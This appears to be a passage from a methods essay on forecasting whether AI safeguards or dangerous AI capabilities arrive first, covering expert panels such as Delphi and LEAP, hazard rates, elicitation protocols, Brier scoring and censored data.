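In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The "catastrophic" level meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

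The experts did this for two futures. In "business as usual", nobody adds measures aimed at AI risks. In the other, governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce them.

| Risk | Catastrophe, business as usual | Catastrophe, with mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

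The probabilities in the first row convert to constant hazards of 0.048 a year in the first scenario and 0.026 in the second. But the second scenario doesn't specify when the efforts begin. If the 12% estimate is for efforts that work from the first day, and they instead take effect after two and a half years, the five-year probability would be about 17%. If the experts had already allowed for a delay, this calculation would count it twice. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short to avoid steering people towards particular numbers, and accept that experts may have imagined different policies. They also did not ask which mitigations would work.

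The panel's absolute numbers may be too high. Its members were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had nominated themselves, and they rated only the risks they said they knew about. Saeri and colleagues note that such experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. This bias might distort the ratio between the scenarios less than the absolute numbers, though an expert who exaggerates the danger could also exaggerate the benefit of acting.

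### When a government might block a release

Unlike these two studies, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has asked its members when a safeguard will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute started the panel in 2025 with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) and 1,400 members of the public. In the survey behind the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panel members estimated when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034.

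If "by 2028" means by the end of that year, the hazard is 0.12 a year until then, 0.20 for the next two years and 0.17 for the four after that. If it means by the beginning of the year, the first value rises by more than half, to 0.19, and the others stay the same.

On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not meet the definition, because Anthropic had already released the models. But a forecaster who only wanted to know when a government would first intervene would have counted it as an arrival.

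Some of the panel's reasons also imply that one safeguard can lower the hazard of another. Panelists who expected a late restriction argued that voluntary restraint, such as Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, takes the place of government action. Those who expected an early restriction took the same decision as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived.

LEAP also asked about the first AI-driven event to kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by the end of 2050. If it does happen, the forecast was a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. An analyst has to multiply these conditional probabilities by 62%, which gives a 31% chance by 2035. Someone who treated 2035 as an ordinary median would estimate nearly twice the hazard.

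An analyst can use the two sets of answers to estimate which event would come first, which LEAP did not ask. If hazards are constant between the stated dates and the arrivals are independent, a government restricts a release before the first major harm in about 82% of histories. This is probably too high, because some forecasters expected harmful events to prompt new rules, and any restriction that responds to the first major harm must come after it.

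The Delphi and LEAP panels also disagree. The LEAP medians imply a 16% chance by 2031 of an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion. The Delphi experts gave a higher probability, 21.5%, to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone that kills a million people or causes the same financial loss by late 2030. The Delphi figure is a mean, and its definition of catastrophe also includes harm to democracy and rights, but a modeller would still get very different hazards from the two studies.

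### How wording changes the answer

Sarma and colleagues report that different wordings of a question about the same event can shift the median date by 10 to 15 years. The effect on the predicted order depends on whether both dates shift. Suppose the medians are 20 years for a capability and 25 for its safeguard, with constant hazards, so that the safeguard comes first 44% of the time. This falls to 35% if the wording adds 12 years only to the safeguard's median, and rises to 56% if it adds them only to the capability's. Adding 12 years to both gives 46%, so using the same wording for both events removes most of the error.

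Estimates of small probabilities can be even more sensitive to how the question is asked. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X", beside examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. This is a reason to be cautious about the biorisk figures, which are all close to 1%.

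LEAP's first report contained a different kind of error. It described three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and stated that the average expert gave the "rapid" one a 23% chance. But the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. That expert would answer 26%. Another expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 26% of the panel to choose "rapid" anyway, would give the same answer.

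After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected the report. It had reason to ask the original question, since a vote in 2030 will settle the answer and let it score the forecasters. Forecasting order brings the same temptation, because it is easier to count how many experts say that a safeguard came first than to establish that it did. But a forecast of what experts will say can't replace a forecast of the order itself.

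### When dates and order disagree

An expert's forecasts of when a capability and its safeguard will arrive may contradict the same expert's view of which will come first. For example, an expert might give the capability a 30% chance of arriving within two years and a 70% chance within five, and give its safeguard 20% and 50%. If the arrivals are independent, fitting a Weibull curve to each pair of probabilities gives the safeguard a 37% chance of coming first.

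Now the analyst asks directly which will come first, and the expert gives the safeguard an 85% chance. This can't be right if, after five years, the capability has arrived in 70% of histories and the safeguard in only 50%. The capability must therefore have come first in at least 20% of histories, so the safeguard's chance of coming first can't be more than 80%. The analyst can check this without fitting a curve.

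If the expert had instead given 60%, the answers would be consistent only if the arrivals were dependent. The expert may have a good reason to expect dependence, such as a developer's promise to hold back a model until its safeguard is ready, or may not have thought about the two dates together. The analyst has to ask which, because changing the 60% to 37% would discard information if the expert had a good reason.

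Analysts can also derive the hazards more directly by asking experts which event will come first. Suppose an expert gives a 63% chance that at least one of the two events will happen within two years, and a 40% chance that the safeguard will come first. If the combined hazard is constant, the first answer implies that it is 0.50 a year. If the 40% applies no matter when the first event happens, the hazards are 0.30 a year for the capability and 0.20 for the safeguard. This method does not assume that the events are independent, but it provides no information about what happens after the first one.

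### Experts who know only one side

Few people know enough about both events. Of the biorisk experts, 59% had a background in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% only in biosecurity and 17% only in laboratory work. People don't learn in either field how quickly a legislature passes a screening law. Subject knowledge may not be enough even to forecast the capability. The virologists in Parry and colleagues' survey made the least accurate forecasts of the laboratory trial, though the differences between groups could be due to chance.

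A multi-state model lets experts divide the work. A specialist in AI evaluation can estimate when the capability will arrive, and a lawyer can estimate how long a rule would take after that. The lawyer doesn't need to predict when the capability will arrive, because the question includes that date.

If one of the two specialists assumes rapid AI progress and the other assumes slow progress, their answers won't fit together. Giving both the same scenarios helps, and LEAP shows how much the scenario can matter. Its median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2050 at 1% after slow progress and 5% after rapid progress. The scenarios also have to be clear. Some people thought LEAP's slow scenario had already come true, while one critic thought it almost impossible by 2030.

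### A protocol for eliciting an order

Mikkola and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet recommend a best method for every elicitation. For an order of arrival, though, an analyst can avoid the worst of these faults in five steps:

1. Define both events. State who decides that each has happened, what evidence counts and whether "by 2028" includes 2028. Allow "never" as an answer.
2. Ask for the order directly, and separately for the probability that each event happens by two or three dates. Use the same wording for both events, and let half of the experts answer about the order first.
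3. Check the order against the dates, show each expert any contradiction, and let the expert decide which answer to change.
4. Ask how each arrival would affect the other, by supposing that one has happened on a stated date. Ask also what could speed up or delay both.
5. Calculate the order for each expert, and only then combine the experts.

Pooling the experts' dates can change the probability that the safeguard comes first, even when the experts agree on it. Suppose one expert gives median arrival times of one year for the capability and two for the safeguard, and another gives 10 and 20. With constant hazards and independent arrivals, both experts' medians imply a 33% chance that the safeguard comes first. But if the analyst pools their dates and draws a capability date and a safeguard date separately at random, as Froolow's simulation did, the chance is 39%.

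If each specialist has answered only about capabilities or only about safeguards, the analyst can't calculate an order from any one person's answers. The nearest equivalent is to pair specialists' answers within each shared scenario and then weight the scenarios by their probabilities. Whether specialists answered about one or both, the analyst should publish the separate results along with the average. An average of 50% could come from a panel that is unsure about the order, or from one in which half the members say 10% and the other half say 90%.

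## Whether forecasts of order can be checked

If a panel gives a safeguard a 40% chance of arriving before a dangerous capability and the capability arrives first, we can't tell from that result alone whether the panel judged the odds correctly. To check forecasts of order, we need a way to score them and enough results for luck to average out, but so far there are very few results for AI.

### Scoring an order

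Suppose a forecaster considers one capability and its safeguard over a fixed period. The forecast is 0.40 for "safeguard first", 0.45 for "capability first" and 0.15 for "neither by the deadline". The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, counts the outcome that happened as 1 and the others as 0, then adds up the squared differences. If the capability comes first, the score is

$$(0.40 - 0)^2 + (0.45 - 1)^2 + (0.15 - 0)^2 = 0.485$$

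Lower scores are better. A forecast that is certain of the right outcome scores 0, one that is certain of a wrong outcome scores 2, and one that gives each outcome a probability of one third always scores 0.667. The forecaster above would score 0.585 if the safeguard came first and 1.085 if neither arrived.

Forecasters can't expect to gain by exaggerating. If the true probabilities are $p_k$ and the forecaster states $q_k$, the expected score is

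$$1 - \sum_k p_k^2 + \sum_k (q_k - p_k)^2$$

Only the last sum depends on the forecast, and it is zero when the forecaster states the true probabilities. The rest depends on how predictable the pair of events is, so a score of 0.5 can be good for one pair and poor for another.

A short deadline brings results sooner but tests forecasts of the order less well. If there is a 90% chance that neither event arrives within a year, a forecaster who correctly gives the three outcomes probabilities of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.90 has an expected score of 0.185. Someone who predicts that nothing will happen does almost as well, with an expected score of 0.200. This problem arose in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions in 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, individual forecasters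 did not beat an algorithm that always predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

### Pairs without a result

Many questions about AI take years to resolve, and some never do. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that only 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023.

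A forecast can also become impossible to check because the measure it depends on is dropped. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress for 2025. One question was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from persuasion, and the median forecast was 40%. OpenAI then removed persuasion from its framework, so the question could not be answered. In a record of arrivals, this would be a censored case, unlike a pair in which the rival event came first, where the order is known.

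Censoring matters when we check calibration. A set of forecasts is calibrated if events given a 40% chance happen about 40% of the time. Suppose a forecaster gave "safeguard first" a 40% chance for each of 20 pairs, with a five-year deadline, and four pairs dropped out after two years because the developers stopped publishing test results.

| Period | Pairs at the start | Safeguard first | Capability first | Dropped out at the end |
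|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–2 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Years 3–5 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

If we ignore the pairs that dropped out, the safeguard came first in 7 of 16, or 44%. If we count them as failures of the safeguard, the share is 35%. The Aalen–Johansen estimator uses each pair for as long as someone was observing it. Twelve of the 20 pairs were still undecided after two years, and the safeguard then came first in three of the eight that remained under observation:

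$$\frac{4}{20} + \frac{12}{20} \times \frac{3}{8} = 42.5\%$$

This assumes that the four missing pairs had the same prospects as the other eight. If developers tend to stop publishing when their results become alarming, the capability was probably close to arriving in the missing pairs, and 42.5% is too high.

Even with complete data, a share based on 20 pairs has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. Researchers have far more data on forecasts in general. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis that found good calibration on average across about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. But good calibration across many forecasts doesn't show that a particular one is right.

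### Thirty-seven pairs

Suppose one forecaster says that the safeguard comes first in 60% of a group of similar pairs, another says 40%, and we have no reason to favour either at the start. The odds in favour of the 60% forecaster rise by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, each time the safeguard comes first, and fall by the same factor each time the capability does.

If the first forecaster is right, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by

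$$0.6 \ln 1.5 - 0.4 \ln 1.5 = 0.081$$

for each pair. Odds of 20 to 1 have a logarithm of 3.00, so the expected evidence reaches that level after 3.00/0.081, or about 37 pairs. The number depends heavily on how far apart the forecasts are.

| Forecasts of "safeguard first" | Pairs needed for expected odds of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 4 |
| 70% and 30% | 9 |
| 60% and 40% | 37 |
| 55% and 45% | 150 |

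By the 37th pair, the odds would have reached 20 to 1 only about 46% of the time, and about 11% of the time the results would favour the wrong forecaster. Pairs in which neither event arrives by the deadline don't help to distinguish the forecasters, so if 15% of pairs end that way, the comparison would need 44 pairs instead of 37.

The pairs also have to be independent. If the same few companies produce all of them, the results will tend to go the same way. With a correlation of 0.2 between any two results, 37 pairs carry about as much information as 4.5 independent ones, and adding more pairs would never raise this above five. The record of AI capabilities and safeguards for 2025 and 2026 had only seven cases. Several were disputed, and most came from two companies.

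Forecasting contests have the same difficulty, even with many more questions. A season of questions can reveal a large difference in skill but not a small one. In the summer of 2026, ten professional forecasters competed against the ten best AI forecasting bots on Metaculus. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points, which was easily enough to show that they were better.

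### How forecasts of capabilities have done

Nobody has published a scored set of forecasts about the order in which AI capabilities and safeguards arrive. We have much more evidence about forecasts of one input, the dates of capabilities. The 2022 tournament had 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute has scored the 38 that have resolved. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI later achieved.

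| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Forecasters have made similar mistakes about capabilities more directly linked to harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's biorisk study, most participants expected AI to match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

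Some forecasts became outdated within weeks. In late 2025, the median expert on the LEAP panel expected the best AI model to solve 33% of the hard problems on a coding benchmark by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That score represents five correct answers out of 15, so two more or fewer would have changed it by about 13 percentage points.

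In another survey, LEAP asked about the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

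The largest errors were about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054 (cited in Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of the prize problems. A few months earlier, top forecasters had put the chance that AI would solve one in 2026 at 5% (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*).

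Todd compared several groups' forecasts over 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months usually took six to 18. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had reached 94% by September 2026. However, Todd's forecast of AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high, and most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

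People can learn from such errors. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) describes a contest whose forecasters badly underestimated AI's mathematics score in the first year. Steinhardt then published forecasts for the second year, and the results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of the predicted ranges, close to the middle.

The 2025 survey also did fairly well. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts were almost exactly right for machine-learning engineering and FrontierMath, seven points too high for coding and 13 points too low for using a computer. The one large error was on Cybench, a set of professional cybersecurity tasks, where forecasters expected 62% and AI scored 82%. Some forecasters had assumed companies would avoid reporting a high score because it would attract scrutiny. The survey's respondents may not be typical, since half expected machines to do every task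 better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

The same survey included questions about thresholds of the kind used in models of order. Forecasters gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity from low to medium, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three happened. The average Brier score is 0.515, slightly worse than the 0.500 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but the biological rating is an important miss. OpenAI first gave that high rating as a precaution, so the outcome depended partly on the company's caution.

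Forecasts can also be too high. In the laboratory trial described earlier, Parry and colleagues found that the median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with access to AI to complete all three core tasks, and virologists predicted 40%, but only 5.2% did. In the group with only the internet, the forecast was 12% and 6.6% succeeded. The difference between the two groups' success rates could easily be due to chance.

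In 2025, AI matched leading virologists on a written test, at least five years earlier than most forecasters had predicted, but gave novices no measurable help in a laboratory. Forecasters had overestimated how soon AI would provide that practical skill. Their hazard rates for "dangerous biological capability" were therefore too low if the milestone is the written test, and too high if it is practical help in a laboratory.

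Forecasts about technology can also be overestimates. *מחקר מאוניברסיטת תל אביב* (בליזובסקי, 2026), an account of the million-forecast study, reports that prediction markets overestimated the chances of events in technology. A 2021 review of 64 AI questions, which Prieto cites, found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred, but it predates most of the surprises.

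### How forecasts of safeguards and laws have done

There is very little evidence about the other input. There are a few scattered results on whether a particular company kept a safety team or announced a breakthrough, but no substantial set of scored forecasts about when AI safeguards work or AI laws take effect. None of the 2025 survey's 11 questions was about a safeguard or a law. LEAP's median forecast for the first government restriction on a release is 2030, so it may take years to score.

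Three indirect pieces of evidence suggest that forecasters may expect safeguards too soon. One comes from the forecasting contest that Steinhardt organised, which included a robustness benchmark that involves classifying images altered to fool the model. In the first year, forecasters expected the best model to reach 70.4%, but it reached 66.6%. Robustness was the only one of the four benchmarks on which progress was slower than forecast.

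Participants in the 2022 tournament also forecast how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 0.32 million tonnes from superforecasters and 0.60 million from domain experts. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Their forecasts for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity were too low. These technologies need factories and large investments, while a company can install a software filter in a day. The errors are therefore a poor guide to forecasts about software filters, but they may be a better guide to forecasts about safeguards that need new institutions or equipment.

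Respondents to the 2025 survey also forecast what share of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%. Public concern can speed up a law, though legislators can act without it.

### When only one hazard is wrong

An error that affects both hazards equally leaves the order unchanged. An error in only one can change it a great deal. Suppose a panel's hazards are the usual 0.3 a year for the capability and 0.2 for the safeguard, but the capability really arrives at three times the forecast rate. The safeguard's chance of coming first is then not 0.40 but

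$$\frac{0.2}{0.9 + 0.2} = 0.18$$

A threefold error in timing is not extreme for benchmark forecasts. In August 2025, Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath gave an expected score for 2030, and AI came close to that score in about a fifth of the time.

The same error would turn the three-way forecast of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15 into true probabilities of about 0.22, 0.76 and 0.02, if the hazards are constant. The Brier score alone would not reveal the mistake. Over many such pairs, the forecast would average 0.52, better than the 0.615 expected if it were correct, because the capability comes first so often that the results are easier to predict and even a wrong forecast can score better. A forecaster who knew the true hazards would average 0.38, so the mistake shows up only when we compare different forecasts for the same pairs.

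Poor calibration shows that a forecast is wrong, but not which part of it is wrong. *Calibration of cause-specific absolute risk for external validation* (Mozumder, Booth and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated patients to show that one faulty hazard can distort the predicted risk of every competing event. It recommends also checking each hazard separately, using the probability that its event would have happened by the deadline if no competing event could happen first. The table applies both checks to the three-way forecast.

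| Probability by the deadline | Forecast | True |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard first | 40% | 22% |
| Capability first | 45% | 76% |
| Safeguard, if nothing else could happen | 59% | 59% |
| Capability, if nothing else could happen | 63% | 95% |

The panel's hazard for the safeguard was correct, as the third row shows, even though the first row suggests that the panel was too optimistic about safety research. To estimate the third and fourth rows from data, an analyst has to treat the rival event as censoring. This is wrong for forecasting the order, but it helps find the faulty hazard. It works only if the two arrivals are independent after adjusting for whatever affects both, and Mozumder and colleagues warn that nobody can test this assumption from the data.

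Errors in the panel's hazard estimates can change which is more likely to come first, the capability or the safeguard. If the capability's true hazard is three times the panel's estimate and the safeguard's is half, as the evidence on robustness and carbon removal might suggest, the safeguard comes first only 10% of the time. If the milestone resembles the laboratory trial and the capability's true hazard is a third of the panel's estimate, the safeguard comes first 67% of the time.

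A panel should therefore not multiply all its capability hazards by three. The right correction depends on the milestone, and forecasters who have already learned from past surprises would be correcting for them twice. It would be safer to publish the predicted order under several multipliers and say which past errors support each one.

### Checks that could start now

The quickest way to get more cases is to forecast many small pairs instead of one large one. A pair might be the first model to pass a named test of cyber skill and the first filter to block 95% of a fixed set of harmful requests from that test. Another might be a new type of jailbreak and the update that stops it. Forecasters should choose the pairs before any results are known and spread them across companies and types of safeguard, because ten pairs from one company may provide little more evidence than one. They should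 also agree in advance how to handle a pair if the company changes its framework or stops publishing results.

Forecasters' accuracy on small pairs may not show who is right about the large ones. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views about existential risk. Forecasters could also practise on software flaws, where thousands of pairs resolve each year, but this would test their general skill rather than their knowledge of AI.

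AI forecasters could answer thousands of questions cheaply, but a multi-state model needs conditional forecasts, such as how soon a safeguard would follow if the capability arrived next year. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that experts still thought them worse than top human forecasters at conditional questions. These questions are also hard to score, because most of the conditions never come true. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are trying to avoid this problem with *Freeciv*, a strategy game. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to observe how often each outcome follows. They could test forecasts of order in the same way, by counting how often one side develops a weapon before its rival develops the defence and comparing the count with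 the forecasts. Skill at the game may not carry over to AI policy.

Tests on past data are faster still. An analyst can give a model only what people knew at the end of 2023, use it to predict the order of events in 2024 and 2025, and score the predictions immediately. But knowledge of what happened can leak into the predictions. *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that papers claiming AI has matched superforecasters rely on questions that had already resolved. An AI trained after the events may have accounts of them in its training data. A person who builds a model of order in 2026 has the same problem, because it is easy to choose states and milestones that fit what happened. The analyst should at least fix the model's structure using one period and score it on a later one.

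Publishing the whole model lets other people find errors that they couldn't see from the final probability alone. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared actual progress on coding tasks with the group's April 2025 model. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as the model's central trajectory, but only 0.66 times as fast as the trajectory in the published graph, because the graph contained an error. Readers with only the graph would have concluded that AI was well behind schedule.

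Published reasoning is useful even when the forecast turns out to be accurate. Before the result on the MATH benchmark was known, Steinhardt listed possible sources of improvement. Most of them contributed, but the list left out the effect of training larger models on more data. Forecasters predicting an order could publish each hazard, the links between them and the events they expect along the way. Someone who correctly predicted "safeguard first" because a law would pass in 2027 should get little credit if the law failed and the safeguard came first only because the capability was late.

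Those intermediate events also allow forecasters to update before either arrival. Suppose a panel thinks there is an 80% chance that the capability's hazard is 0.3 a year and a 20% chance that it is 0.9, with the safeguard's hazard at 0.2. The safeguard's chance of coming first is then 36%. The panel also forecasts an early milestone on the way to the capability, with a hazard of 1 a year at the slower pace and 3 a year at the faster one. If the milestone arrives after three months, the evidence favours the faster pace by a factor of

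$$\frac{3e^{-3 \times 0.25}}{1e^{-1 \times 0.25}} = 1.8$$

This raises the probability of the faster pace from 20% to 31% and lowers the safeguard's chance of coming first to 33%. One early milestone should therefore change the forecast only a little. If four milestones in a row each took three months, the probability of the faster pace would rise to 73% and the safeguard's chance of coming first would fall to 24%.

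Forecasters seem to update cautiously. LEAP asked its members in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, after nine months in which AI had passed several milestones early. When Parry and colleagues told forecasters the disappointing results of the laboratory trial, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Neither response is clearly wrong, because nobody had written down beforehand how much each result should change the forecasts.

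A panel that updates on capability milestones also needs milestones for the safeguard, such as a first successful test or a bill leaving committee. If these also came early enough to show that the safeguard's hazard had tripled to 0.6, the safeguard would have a 40% chance of coming first, even at the capability's faster pace.
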